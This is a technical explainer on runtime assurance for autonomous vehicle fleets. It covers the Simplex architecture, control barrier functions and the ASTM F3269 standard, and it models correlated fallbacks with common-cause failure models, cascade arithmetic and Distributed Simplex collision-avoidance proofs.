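# Correlated fallbacks in autonomous fleets and between opposing runtime assurance systems

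## How runtime assurance works and what changes with many units

Runtime assurance is a method for running a vehicle under a controller that nobody has been able to verify. A monitor watches the vehicle, and when the unverified controller is about to break a safety limit, a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance takes over. The monitor and the verified controller together make up the vehicle's safety layer. Aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots all use versions of it. Machine learning has added to the demand. Commercial aviation reserves the label "extremely improbable" for failures at around one in a billion flight hours, and neural network controllers are often too complex for any rigorous guarantee, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. Runtime assurance reduces the problem to verifying the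 safety layer, which is small.

Most of the theory concerns one vehicle. It leaves open how many vehicles will switch to their fallbacks at the same moment when a whole fleet carries the same monitor, and whether their recoveries will interfere with each other.

The standard form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade factory and defence control software while the plant keeps running. The usual protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and take the majority output. This doesn't protect against design errors, because every copy has the same ones. It also makes upgrades awkward, because a new version installed on a minority of the machines has no effect, while a faulty one installed on the majority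 brings the system down. Simplex instead pairs two deliberately different controllers that both meet the safety requirement. Forty identical drones have the same problem as the copies, because they all run the same safety layer and share its design errors.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and cited the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 had a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary controller could still fly it.

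### One aircraft, step by step

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had begun fielding less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

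Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller normally runs the vehicle and is capable but unverified; in the F-16, it is the pilot. The baseline controller is simple and verified. The decision module contains the switching rule, which determines when control moves between the two controllers. A fallback is one unit's switch to its baseline controller.

In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes an action. The decision module predicts where the action would put the vehicle one step later, then simulates the baseline controller from there. If the simulated recovery stays within the limits throughout and ends somewhere known to be safe, the action is allowed. Otherwise the baseline controller acts. The module does not check whether the proposed action is a good one. In Sha's formulation, a command that might lead to instability is always rejected, and any other command is allowed.

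For the F-16, the test compares the projected recovery path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer. The designers wanted the switch to come late, because pilots would turn the system off if it intervened needlessly. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they could not tolerate waiting any longer. The designers concluded from the pilots' ratings that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance.

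The baseline controller then rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. A single fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify beforehand and easier for a pilot to trust.

The module needs a separate rule for handing control back. If it returns control as soon as the danger test clears, the vehicle can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. This switching, called chattering, wears actuators and interrupts whatever the vehicle was doing. A latched design keeps the fallback active until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, keeps control of the aircraft until the flight path is clear of terrain.

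Auto GCAS was required first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. It also has a list of situations in which it must not act at all. Aerial refuelling is one of them, presumably because the tanker is only a few metres away. If so, the designers foresaw only one case of another aircraft flying close by, and they handled it by switching the system off.

### Recoverable states and control barrier functions

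Everything in the decision module depends on the concept of a recoverable state, one from which the baseline controller can keep the unit safe from then on. Being recoverable is a stricter condition than being safe now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. At 31 metres he is still safe, but if he is closing too fast to turn away in time, he will soon be within 30 metres.

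In a simplified version of the F-16 case that ignores the roll, the aircraft is sinking at speed v from height z over flat ground, and the pull-up can slow the descent by at most a. The aircraft loses at least v²/(2a) of height before it stops sinking, so it can recover only if z is greater than that. A 5 g pull, less gravity, gives a of about 40 metres per second squared, so an aircraft sinking at 200 metres per second needs 500 metres. It can recover from 600 metres, but at 400 metres it will hit the ground even with the maximum pull-up, although it is still undamaged.

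Whether an aircraft can recover depends on its baseline controller. With a gentler pull-up, the same aircraft at 600 metres might already be unable to recover. Calling a state "recoverable" therefore requires specifying the recovery manoeuvre, which becomes important once a second vehicle can interfere with it.

A control barrier function turns the margin into one number, h, which is non-negative where the system is safe and negative elsewhere. In the example, h = 2az − v². The safety layer then permits only those actions for which the rate of change of h satisfies

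dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the inequality always holds, a system that starts with h non-negative keeps it so. That is a theorem about the model. It also requires that some action within the vehicle's power satisfies the inequality at every safe state. Here the full pull-up always does.

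With α(h) = h and time in seconds, the inequality allows the aircraft sinking at 200 metres per second to follow any command it can execute at 1,000 metres. At 600 metres it requires an upward acceleration of at least 20 m/s², half the maximum, and at 500 metres it requires the full 40 m/s². This kind of filter picks the permitted action closest to the advanced controller's command, so it intervenes gradually. Auto GCAS instead uses a simulated trajectory and a switch. In a fleet of filtered vehicles, there may be no distinct moment of fallback to count, but one event can still push all the vehicles the same way at once.

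### Contracts between components

Even a single vehicle contains several controllers that rely on each other. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) handles this dependence with assume-guarantee contracts, each of which specifies how a component will behave as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. If one component guarantees q whenever p holds, and a second guarantees p unconditionally, their contracts combine to guarantee q.

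Phan and colleagues give the example of a small ground rover that must visit targets without running out of power. When the battery runs low, the mission planner's baseline controller sends the rover back to the last power station it passed. This is safe only if the navigation component can get there on a known energy budget, roughly the energy used on the outward trip. Navigation's baseline controller guarantees this by retracing the recorded path, but its advanced controller does not. So when the planner falls back to its baseline controller, a hard-wired signal makes navigation fall back too. They call this coordinated switching.

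The planner falls back when the battery holds no more energy than the rover needs to travel outward for one more planning period, turn around, and return to the station. In the simulation, the fallback came at 29.07 units out of 100, and the rover reached the station with 0.07 left. The simulation assumed no errors in steering or position, so a real rover would need a larger reserve.

Fleet designers may give too little attention to one requirement in this work. The baseline controllers must together satisfy the safety properties of the whole system, in case every component has to switch to its baseline. The equivalent for a fleet would be a proof that it is safe with every unit in fallback at once, which verifying each unit separately does not provide.

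### Four problems that appear with many units

Fallbacks are correlated when several units fall back together more often than they would by chance. Correlation can arise in more than one way and can cause harm even if no vehicles collide. Four problems need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not help with the others.

1. A common trigger is one event that meets the switching rule of many units at once: jamming removes satellite positioning over a valley, and forty drones that may not fly their missions without it fall back within the same second.
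2. A cascade is a chain in which one unit's fallback manoeuvre meets the switching rule of its neighbours: an aircraft pulls up to clear a ridge, climbs towards the aircraft above it, and sets off that aircraft's collision avoidance.
3. A mass fallback can overload a shared resource: thirty delivery drones all return to a landing site that can take two a minute, and the last of them run out of battery in the queue.
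4. Two sides' fallbacks can trigger each other: one navy's patrol drones close into a defensive formation after a near miss, the other navy's monitors classify the formation as a threat, and the response of those drones sets off the first group again.

People connect the last case with a flash war, a hypothesised conflict that interacting automated systems start or escalate faster than humans can intervene. Whether fallbacks would intensify or reduce such a conflict is a separate, contested question.

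### Why a proof for one vehicle does not settle them

The proof for a single unit uses a model that gives the vehicle's next state from its present state and its action, and shows that the safety layer always leads from one recoverable state to another. Nothing else in the model reacts to the vehicle. The surroundings are a stored terrain map for Auto GCAS and stationary obstacles for the rover, which can also stop instantaneously. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly, and a neighbour that swerves because the vehicle swerved is such a departure.

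Including the neighbouring vehicle in the model helps, but designers must then specify what it will do. Hobbs and colleagues simulate two vehicles in a line with a joint recovery, in which the rear one brakes as hard as it can while the front one accelerates as hard as it can, so a small gap is enough. If the front vehicle instead had a separately designed safety layer that also recovered by braking, some states that the rear vehicle's monitor counts as recoverable could end in a collision, even though each vehicle did exactly what its own designers had verified.

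A designer could instead treat the neighbour as a disturbance, an unknown effect that stays within fixed bounds, and prove that the vehicle stays safe for every effect within them. Bounds that cover only ordinary flying would not guarantee safety during a mass fallback, but bounds wide enough to include a neighbour's emergency pull-up shrink the set of recoverable states, so the vehicles must keep far apart or fall back often. Distributed Simplex, which extends the architecture to groups of vehicles, includes the neighbours in the proof directly.

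Single-unit proofs do not cover common triggers and overloaded resources, for a different reason. Such a proof concerns what happens after a unit switches to its fallback, not how often it switches or whether the other thirty-nine units switch in the same second. Similarly, the rover's contract guarantees arrival at the power station but does not address whether another rover is already using it. This reasoning shows that the proofs leave a gap, but the designer has to measure how much it matters for a particular fleet.

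### What ASTM F3269 covers

The main published standard for this kind of design is F3269, from the standards body ASTM International. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), replaced the first edition, from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. The committee wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind, but it may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems.

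The ASTM standard sets requirements for the parts of a safety layer: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions (the standard's term for baseline controllers). The designer must determine the system's coverage, which is the set of operating conditions where some monitor can detect the misbehaviour and some recovery function can deal with it. The designer must use the safety layer only within that set, and must account for delays from sensor input to completed recovery. As best practice, ASTM recommends an acceptable false alarm rate and a design that prevents chattering.

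The body of the standard does not address fleets, and none of the titles of its five appendices mentions them. ASTM wrote it for a single runtime assurance system bounding a "larger system", such as an avionics subsystem, an air vehicle or an unmanned aircraft system. It allows several runtime assurance systems as long as their outputs are independent, but independence means only that they do not compete to output the same data. Two drones on a collision course meet that condition, since each commands its own motors.

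When several monitoring functions in one system might recommend different recoveries, the standard requires an arbitrator to choose between them, so that exactly one source is in control at any time. It does not require an arbitrator between aircraft. A fleet operator could therefore comply fully for each aircraft without considering what happens when all of them fall back together.

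## Estimating how many units will fall back at once

If each of 100 drones falls back about once in a hundred hours, the fleet averages about one fallback an hour, and an operator can plan for that. But the average would be the same if no drone fell back for 99 hours and all 100 fell back in the hundredth. So the designer also needs to know how likely it is that ten, fifty or all of the drones will fall back together.

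### Listing the common triggers

A unit falls back when an input to its switching rule crosses a threshold, so the designer can list common triggers by going through those inputs one by one. For each input, the designer identifies its source, the other units that share that source, and what single event would push the input over the threshold for all of them.

In nuclear engineering, a common-cause failure requires both a failure cause and a coupling factor, the condition that lets the cause reach several components (*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, 2022). If jamming makes forty drones fall back at once, the jamming is the cause, and the coupling factor is that all forty read the same satellites and compare the result with the same threshold. A designer can rarely prevent jamming but controls much of the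 coupling.

| Input to the switching rule | Event that reaches many units | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Jamming, false signals, a solar storm | All units in the affected area |
| Radio link | Jamming, failure of a relay or ground station | All units that use that link |
| Software and maps | A faulty update, a wrong terrain height, a clock error | All units with that version, wherever they are |
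| Weather | A gust front, icing, fog | Units in one area, often over minutes |
| Unfamiliar scenes | Smoke, or a power cut that darkens every traffic light | Units in one area with the same perception software |
| An opponent's tactic | Decoys, close passes, jamming aimed at the threshold | As many as the opponent can reach |

Spreading the fleet out helps against weather but not against a faulty update. The last row differs from the others because an opponent who has found the threshold can use it again whenever he chooses, so past frequency is a poor guide to future frequency.

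Maintenance belongs on the list too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) database of common-cause failures includes drifting setpoints, poor calibration procedures and installation errors, and a fleet with one ground crew shares all of these. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes estimates drawn from that database. In the starting estimates, the share of failures that involve several components at once is two to three times higher for environmental causes than for all causes together. The data come from nuclear plant equipment, so they apply to drones only by analogy, but they are a reason to start with the environmental rows of the table.

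### A swarm design with its triggers written down

Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, specify their switching rules in enough detail to try this on. The design is for search and rescue over sparsely populated country. It is a concept, and they leave the hardware, the formal verification of the monitor and the flight tests to future work. Each drone carries a safety monitor on its own isolated hardware, which enforces three contracts:

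- **Propulsion.** If a motor's speed departs too far from its command, or the battery voltage drops too low, the drone must keep below a safe speed.
- **Navigation.** If a standard measure of satellite positioning quality gets too poor, the drone lands.
- **Communication.** If the heartbeat from the swarm's radio mesh stops for too long, or the signal becomes too weak against the noise, the drone returns to base.

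Motor faults mostly affect one drone at a time. The other two contracts depend on inputs that the whole swarm shares, so jamming over the search area could force every drone within range to land. The communication contract also has a less obvious common trigger, the failure of the optional ground relay that extends the mesh over a large area. Giacomossi and colleagues specify that a drone returns to base whenever it loses the mesh, whether its own radio or the relay has failed, so one relay failure can send back every drone that depends on it.

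Their reliability model has no term for any of this. It follows a single vehicle through three states: normal operation, degraded but safe, and hazardous, which means an uncontrolled crash. The rate of hazardous failures is approximately

λ_haz ≈ λ_FC · (1 − C) + λ_monitor

where λ_FC is the failure rate of the flight computer, C is the fraction of its faults that the monitor catches, and λ_monitor is the rate of undetected faults in the monitor's own hardware. With assumed rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ per hour and a target of 10⁻⁷, C has to exceed 0.9991. The arithmetic is right, but the number of vehicles appears nowhere in it. A drone on its way back to base is in the "degraded but safe" state, so if 100 drones turned back in the same minute the model would count 100 successes. The paper does warn about common-cause failures, but the warning concerns the monitor and the mission computer inside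 one airframe, which might share a power bus or a clock line.

A separate fault tree covers mid-air collisions, but it has no numbers. Two drones on a collision course hit each other only if cooperative planning and reactive avoidance both fail. Cooperative planning presumably needs the radio mesh. If so, a mesh failure that sends every drone home also removes one of the two protections against collision on the way.

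The swarm's response to losing a drone has a similar limit, because it depends on healthy neighbours to take over the drone's search area. In the worked example they do so within half a second, but the only fault is one bad motor on one drone. After a common trigger, there may be no healthy neighbours left.

Giacomossi and colleagues anticipated a simultaneous return. Each drone flies home in an altitude corridor fixed in advance by its ID number. The drones don't have to negotiate, so the scheme should work even if every radio fails. But it scales badly, because with 10 metres between corridors, 100 drones would need nearly a kilometre of height. It also doesn't cover drones that must land immediately because their positioning has failed, and these may descend through the corridors below them.

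### The beta-factor model

The estimate should include each common trigger on the list separately, with its frequency and the units it affects. If the ground relay fails once in 2,000 hours and every drone depends on it, the whole fleet turns back about once in 2,000 hours from that cause alone. Statistical common-cause models are for the remaining dependencies. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes them as covering dependencies whose mechanisms the plant model does not represent explicitly. Ma and colleagues would also represent a single digital fault that disables many components explicitly, in the logic of the plant model.

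The nuclear industry developed common cause failure models because one shared cause can disable any number of backup pumps. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) is a standard reference for the later ones. The beta-factor model is the simplest. According to a literature review by Punnekkat, it became the de facto choice because the cross-industry safety standard IEC 61508 covers it.

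The model divides each unit's fallback rate λ into two parts. A share β comes from events that hit every unit, and the rest comes from events that hit that unit alone:

λ = βλ + (1 − β)λ

If 100 drones each have a 1% chance of falling back in any hour, and they fall back independently, the number of fallbacks in an hour follows a binomial distribution. The probability of ten or more is 7.6 × 10⁻⁸. If the fleet flew day and night, that would happen about once in 1,500 years.

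Now let β be 0.1. Each drone still has a 1% chance of falling back per hour, and the fleet still averages one fallback an hour. But a tenth of each drone's rate, 0.1% an hour, now comes from events that make all 100 drones fall back together. The chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000 per hour, or about one every four months if the fleet flies eight hours a day. Ten or more fallbacks in an hour are roughly 13,000 times as likely as when β is 0.

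The weakness of the beta-factor model is that it assumes every shared event makes all units fail. Other models relax this assumption. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at some rate, and each unit fails with a fixed probability per shock. In the alpha-factor model, which the NRC uses, α_k is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k units.

The difference matters a great deal for a fleet. In all three cases below, each drone has a 1% chance of falling back per hour, and when one does, any other given drone has about a 10% chance of falling back in the same event.

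| Chance that a shock trips each drone | Time between shocks | Drones per shock |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 hours | 100 |
| 50% | 250 hours | about 50 |
| 10% | 10 hours | about 10 |

A test with two drones could not distinguish these fleets, even though one needs room for ten drones several times a week and another needs room for 100 a few times a year. For the same reason, *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026), a study of when to repair partly failed networks, compares 31 failure models that all share one pairwise beta factor. The study also assumes that every component is equally likely to be among those that fail. That assumption fits a software fault better than a jammer, which affects whichever drones are in the valley.

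Nuclear plant data suggest that common-cause events usually affect only part of a group. Ma and colleagues list 405 such events in the NRC database from 1997 to 2020, of which 69, about one in six, were complete, meaning that the whole group failed. Most of the components are machines such as pumps and valves, which wear and corrode at different rates. Forty copies of one program differ less, so a shared event may be more likely to affect them all.

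### The one-factor threshold model

Fleet designers usually want to know what share of the units will fall back at once, and a model from banking gives a formula for it. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) models how many loans in a large portfolio will default together. A loan defaults when the borrower's assets fall below a threshold, and borrowers' assets move together because they share an economy. Similarly, a drone falls back when its safety margin drops below a threshold, and shared weather, satellites and software make the margins of different drones move together.

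Write the condition of drone i as

X_i = √ρ · Y + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i

Y is the shared part and Z_i is the drone's own part. Y and all the Z_i are independent standard normal variables, and ρ is the correlation between the X values of any two drones. A drone falls back when its X_i is below a threshold c, set so that this happens with probability p.

Suppose the shared part Y is known. The drones are then independent, and each falls back with probability

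p(Y) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Y) / √(1 − ρ) )

where N is the cumulative normal distribution and N⁻¹ its inverse. In a very large fleet the share that switches is almost exactly p(Y), so the only remaining uncertainty is Y. The probability that more than a share x of the fleet switches is therefore

P(share > x) = 1 − N( (√(1 − ρ) · N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ )

For p = 1%, x = 20% and ρ = 0.5, the expression inside the outer N is (0.707 × (−0.842) + 2.326) / 0.707, or 2.45. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.45 with probability 0.7%. The table gives the same calculation for other correlations, with the average kept at one fallback per hundred drones per hour.

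| Correlation ρ | More than a fifth of the fleet switches | More than half switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.3 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 140 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Because the average is fixed, there must be fewer events once each one involves the whole fleet, so the first column peaks before ρ reaches one.

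These figures assume a very large fleet. In a smaller one, chance differences between drones add some spread. Vasicek corrects for this approximately by replacing ρ with ρ + (1 − ρ)/n for n equal units. With 100 drones and ρ = 0.1, the correction raises the estimated chance of losing more than a fifth from 0.7 to 1.7 in a million, while summing the model directly gives 3.6 in a million. At ρ = 0.5 the correction makes little difference.

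A designer sizing a landing site can invert the formula to find the share of units falling back at once that the fleet will exceed only once in 1,000 hours. In Vasicek's example, p is 1% and ρ is 0.4. The standard deviation of the share is 2.77%, and the once-in-a-thousand level is 11.0 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution with the same spread. For 100 drones, the designer would plan for about 31 falling back at once, rather than the ten that a normal distribution would give.

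The "1 in 10 trillion" figure should not be taken literally, because a single software fault that grounds the fleet once in a million hours would be far more likely than that. Using a normal distribution assumes that extreme shared events are very rare, which may not be true of a real fleet. The beta-factor model makes the opposite assumption. With β = 0.1, two given drones fall back in the same hour about as often as in the one-factor model with ρ at about 0.46. But the chance that more than 90% of the fleet falls back at once is 1 in 1,000 in the beta-factor model and under one in a million in the one-factor model. A careful estimate would use the threshold model for gradual influences such as wind and add the all-or-nothing events separately.

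*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) simulates a drone swarm with a more flexible model, a vine copula, which represents each drone's own failure probability separately from the dependence between drones. Observed failures are then used to refine the dependence. The model can link neighbouring drones more closely than distant ones, but it requires estimating many more parameters.

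### Why identical rules push the correlation towards one

A switching rule is normally deterministic, so two drones that run the same rule on the same inputs switch together every time, and ρ is one however rarely they switch. Any independence between them has to come from differences in their inputs, such as position, battery charge, sensor noise or the obstacle ahead.

ρ depends on the trigger as well as on the fleet. For low battery it may be small, provided the drones took off at different times. For loss of satellite positioning it may be close to one, because the reading degrades for every drone and each compares it with the same threshold. A fleet-wide average over both triggers would be misleading, because the frequent, harmless battery fallbacks would dominate it and hide the rare event that grounds the whole fleet.

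More precise sensors can cause more drones to fall back at once, because noise in each drone's reading spreads the fallbacks out a little in time. Precise sensors are still worth having, but the designer can't count on the remaining noise to stagger the fallbacks.

### Adding cascades

So far, we have assumed that fallbacks share a cause but do not trigger one another. In a cascade, one fallback triggers others. *Failure-Sentient Composition For Swarm-Based Drone Services* (2023) describes how a fault in one drone of a delivery swarm affects healthy drones because the swarm behaves as a single unit.

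Let R be the average number of further fallbacks that one fallback directly triggers. The first fallback triggers R others, those trigger R² between them, and so on. If R is below one, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

An R of 0.5 gives a total of two fallbacks for each initial one, 0.8 gives five, and 0.9 gives ten. The total grows steeply as R approaches 1, so a small error in R there causes a large error in the estimate. If R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and the cascade can continue until no drones remain within reach.

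Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. Suppose R is 0.9 and the number of fallbacks each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. About 41% of cascades then stop at the first drone. Since the average is ten, some of the others must be far larger, and in a fleet of 100 the number of drones would limit their size.

A cascade multiplies the number of fallbacks that a common trigger causes. If a gust front trips 20 drones and R is 0.5, the expected total is 40, as long as the fleet is large enough that chains of fallbacks rarely overlap. R depends on spacing. Drones scattered over a search area may hardly affect each other, but R may rise from near zero to above one within an hour as they converge on one base. A designer should therefore estimate R for the crowded conditions that a mass return creates.

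### What data would fix the numbers

Suppose a manufacturer has flown its drones one at a time for 100,000 hours and recorded 1,000 fallbacks. These data are enough to estimate the fallback rate λ, 1% per hour, to within a few per cent of its value. They can't be used to estimate β, because βλ and (1 − β)λ add up to λ whatever β is. The manufacturer would expect the same record whether the drones in a fleet never fall back together or always do. The data can't be used to estimate ρ either, or R, since a drone flying alone has no neighbours to trigger.

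The same gap exists in the nuclear industry. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that analysts generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate and very little about the common-cause share. Even national records contain few common-cause events. Ma and colleagues count 164 in the database from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they expect estimation to get harder as the events get rarer.

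To estimate β, an operator needs logs from many units operating together, with synchronised clocks and a recorded cause for each fallback. Counting how many events involved one drone, two drones and so on gives the alpha factors directly. But the complete fleet has to fly about 3,000 hours without a whole-fleet fallback to show with 95% confidence that such fallbacks occur less than once in 1,000 hours. For 100 drones that is 300,000 drone-hours, in conditions that include the jamming and weather of real service.

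Deliberate tests are cheaper. The operator can jam positioning on a test range, switch off the relay or load a corrupted map, and count how many drones fall back. This measures the share of drones that switch once the event has happened. The operator needs another source to estimate how often the event happens, and an opponent's tactic may have no meaningful frequency.

The correlation ρ is easier to estimate, because the operator does not need to observe any fallbacks. Each drone can log its margin from the switching threshold during ordinary flights, and the operator can calculate how closely the drones' margins move together. The weakness of this method is that margins may look unrelated in calm weather but all collapse in a storm, so the operator should repeat the calculation for the worst conditions in the logs.

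To estimate R, the operator forces one drone in a formation to fall back and counts which others follow, repeating the test at several spacings. The operator forces the first fallback because a cascade and a common trigger can look alike in ordinary logs. Fallback rates alone also allow a rough check. If a drone has a 1% chance of falling back per hour when flying alone and a 1.25% chance in formation, under otherwise identical conditions, then 1/(1 − R) is 1.25 and R is about 0.2.

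A new fleet will have none of these data. Nuclear analysts without such data use partial beta methods, which *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* also describes. Engineers score a design on attributes that help prevent common-cause failures, weight the scores, and convert them into a value for β. Because this value is a structured judgement, a designer who uses it should rerun the fleet estimate with β several times higher. In the 100-drone example, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 brings the whole fleet down about once in 333 hours, but would not change the test records of the individual drones.

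## Making one unit's fallback safe for its neighbours

After estimating that thirty drones may fall back in the same second, a designer still has to find out whether they will hit each other. That depends on how much each drone's recovery relies on the others. A head-on encounter between two drones shows the problem.

Suppose the drones are 4 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second. Each can brake at up to 5 m/s², and a gap of less than 2 metres counts as a collision. If both brake as hard as they can, the gap shrinks by 1.25 metres to 2.75 metres. If only one brakes, it shrinks by 2.5 metres to 1.5 metres, which is a collision. A monitor built on the assumption that both drones will brake will classify the starting position as recoverable, and it will be wrong whenever the neighbour doesn't brake.

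The numbers come from a simulation in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020). The paper gives no unit of length, so the metres are only for illustration. In Distributed Simplex, the paper's scheme, each unit has its own advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module. Each unit senses the positions and velocities of neighbours within a fixed radius, but the units don't transmit their next actions to each other, and no central computer directs them.

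### A barrier function for each pair

Distributed Simplex gives every pair of neighbours its own control barrier function. For two units at distance d, closing at speed v, it is

h = √(4a(d − d_min)) − v

where a is the maximum acceleration and d_min the smallest permitted distance. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the two units can still stop in time if both brake fully, so h is the speed they have in hand. In the example, h is √40 − 5, or about 1.3 metres per second. A unit may also have barrier functions for limits that concern it alone. The fleet as a whole is in a recoverable state when every one of these functions is non-negative.

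As with a single vehicle, the rate of change of h must stay above −α(h), but here that rate depends on the accelerations of two units. Mehmood and colleagues set α(h) = γh³. With γ = 0.5, a value they used in a later simulation, the two drones in the example must accelerate away from each other at a combined 6.74 m/s². A central controller could divide this between them in any way. Without one, the drones need a fixed rule. Distributed Simplex splits the requirement equally, so each drone must supply at least 3.37 m/s².

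If each drone supplies its half of the required braking, the pair brakes hard enough to be safe. But the rule forbids some safe combinations, such as one drone braking at 5 m/s² and the other at 1.74 m/s². Neither drone could supply the full 6.74 m/s² alone, because each can brake at no more than 5 m/s².

Anyone implementing the scheme should use the journal version by Mehmood, Roy and colleagues (2022), which has the same title, because the 2020 text omits the division by two in its general formula for a unit's permitted actions.

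### The baseline controller and the switching rule

The baseline controller considers only accelerations that satisfy the unit's half of every pair constraint and any limits of its own. Among these, it picks the one that raises the barrier functions fastest, weighting each function h by 1/h so that the neighbour closest to a violation counts most. It compares them by assuming that the neighbours will not accelerate. If that assumption is wrong, the controller may choose a worse acceleration, but it will still satisfy the constraints and limits. The calculation is a linear program, which a small computer can solve in every control cycle.

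The decision module calculates how far each h could fall within one time step if both units chose the worst accelerations. If any h is smaller than that, the unit falls back. In the example, the worst accelerations would reduce h by about 1.8 over a step of 0.1 seconds. Since h is only 1.3, the drones fall back. The module returns control to the advanced controller when the units pass the same test over m steps, where m is greater than one. This guarantees the advanced controller at least m steps before the next fallback.

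In the 2020 version, both drones evaluate the same function of the same distance and speed. With exact sensing they therefore switch in the same cycle, so whenever a neighbour causes a fallback, at least two drones fall back together. In the journal version, one drone can switch without the other, because each tests the command its own advanced controller has proposed and assumes worst-case behaviour only from its neighbours.

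One-step tests of this kind take very little computing. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), their guarantees are only as accurate as the barrier functions they use, and the tests become overcautious when those functions are restrictive.

### The safety theorem

The theorem in the 2020 paper is that no pair will ever collide if every unit runs the scheme and the fleet starts in a recoverable state. The proof is by induction on time steps. The inductive step starts with an arbitrary pair and the assumption that every pair is recoverable now.

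- If at least one of the two units is under its advanced controller, its decision module has just established that the pair cannot become unrecoverable within this step, whatever either unit does.
- If both are under their baseline controllers, both satisfy their halves of the constraint, so h stays non-negative.

Either way the pair is still recoverable one step later. The same argument then applies to the next step, and so on.

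The proof covers any mixture of modes, including every unit in fallback at once.

In the journal version, the theorem also requires the baseline controller's optimisation to have a solution at every step and all units to update simultaneously. The 2020 paper had called simultaneous updating a simplification that "can be relaxed", but the journal version concludes that equal halves make it necessary. A designer would also need extra margin to cover two smaller gaps. The barrier inequality has to hold at every instant, but the units keep each acceleration constant for a whole step, and the revised switching test ignores the error in its own approximation of h.

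The theorem does not cover why the units fell back together or what happens to their mission. The baseline controller only keeps units apart, so forty search drones that all switched to it would avoid each other but stop searching. If they switched because they had lost satellite positioning, they would also need to land, which this baseline controller cannot do. A designer could treat the landing routine as another advanced controller, so that the pairwise constraints still apply during the descent. The theorem allows this because it assumes nothing about the advanced controller, but the drones would need a way to sense each other without satellite positioning.

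Meeting a mission's obligations requires monitoring across vehicles. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), on reconnaissance swarms, points out that a mission violation can be spread across several vehicles, so that no single vehicle's monitor could detect it.

### What the simulations can show

Mehmood and colleagues tested the 2020 scheme in three simulations. In the first, 15 units flocked in a plane for 50 seconds. The advanced controller followed the Reynolds rules, a standard flocking model in which each unit steers away from close neighbours, towards the middle of the group, and in the group's average direction. Under these rules alone, units came closer together than the minimum distance several times before the flock settled at around 40 seconds. With Distributed Simplex and the same starting positions, no units came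 too close, and the flock settled at around 18 seconds. On average, the units spent 2.47% of the time under the baseline controller.

That is an average of about 1.2 seconds per unit. An operator planning for mass fallbacks would also need to know how many of the 15 units were in fallback at once, which the average does not show.

The second simulation had four ground rovers, each with four way-points to visit. Their advanced controllers steered each rover straight toward its next way-point without accounting for the others. These routes would have made the rovers collide, but they kept their distance from each other over 37 seconds.

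The third was a microgrid, a small power network disconnected from the main grid. It had six buses, or connection points, and four of them carried inverters. The voltages stayed within their limits for the two seconds of the simulation. Each limit concerned a single node, so this case did not test the splitting of constraints between neighbours. The voltage also jumped at every switch between controllers, because the baseline controller pushed it down from the upper limit and the advanced controller then took over again.

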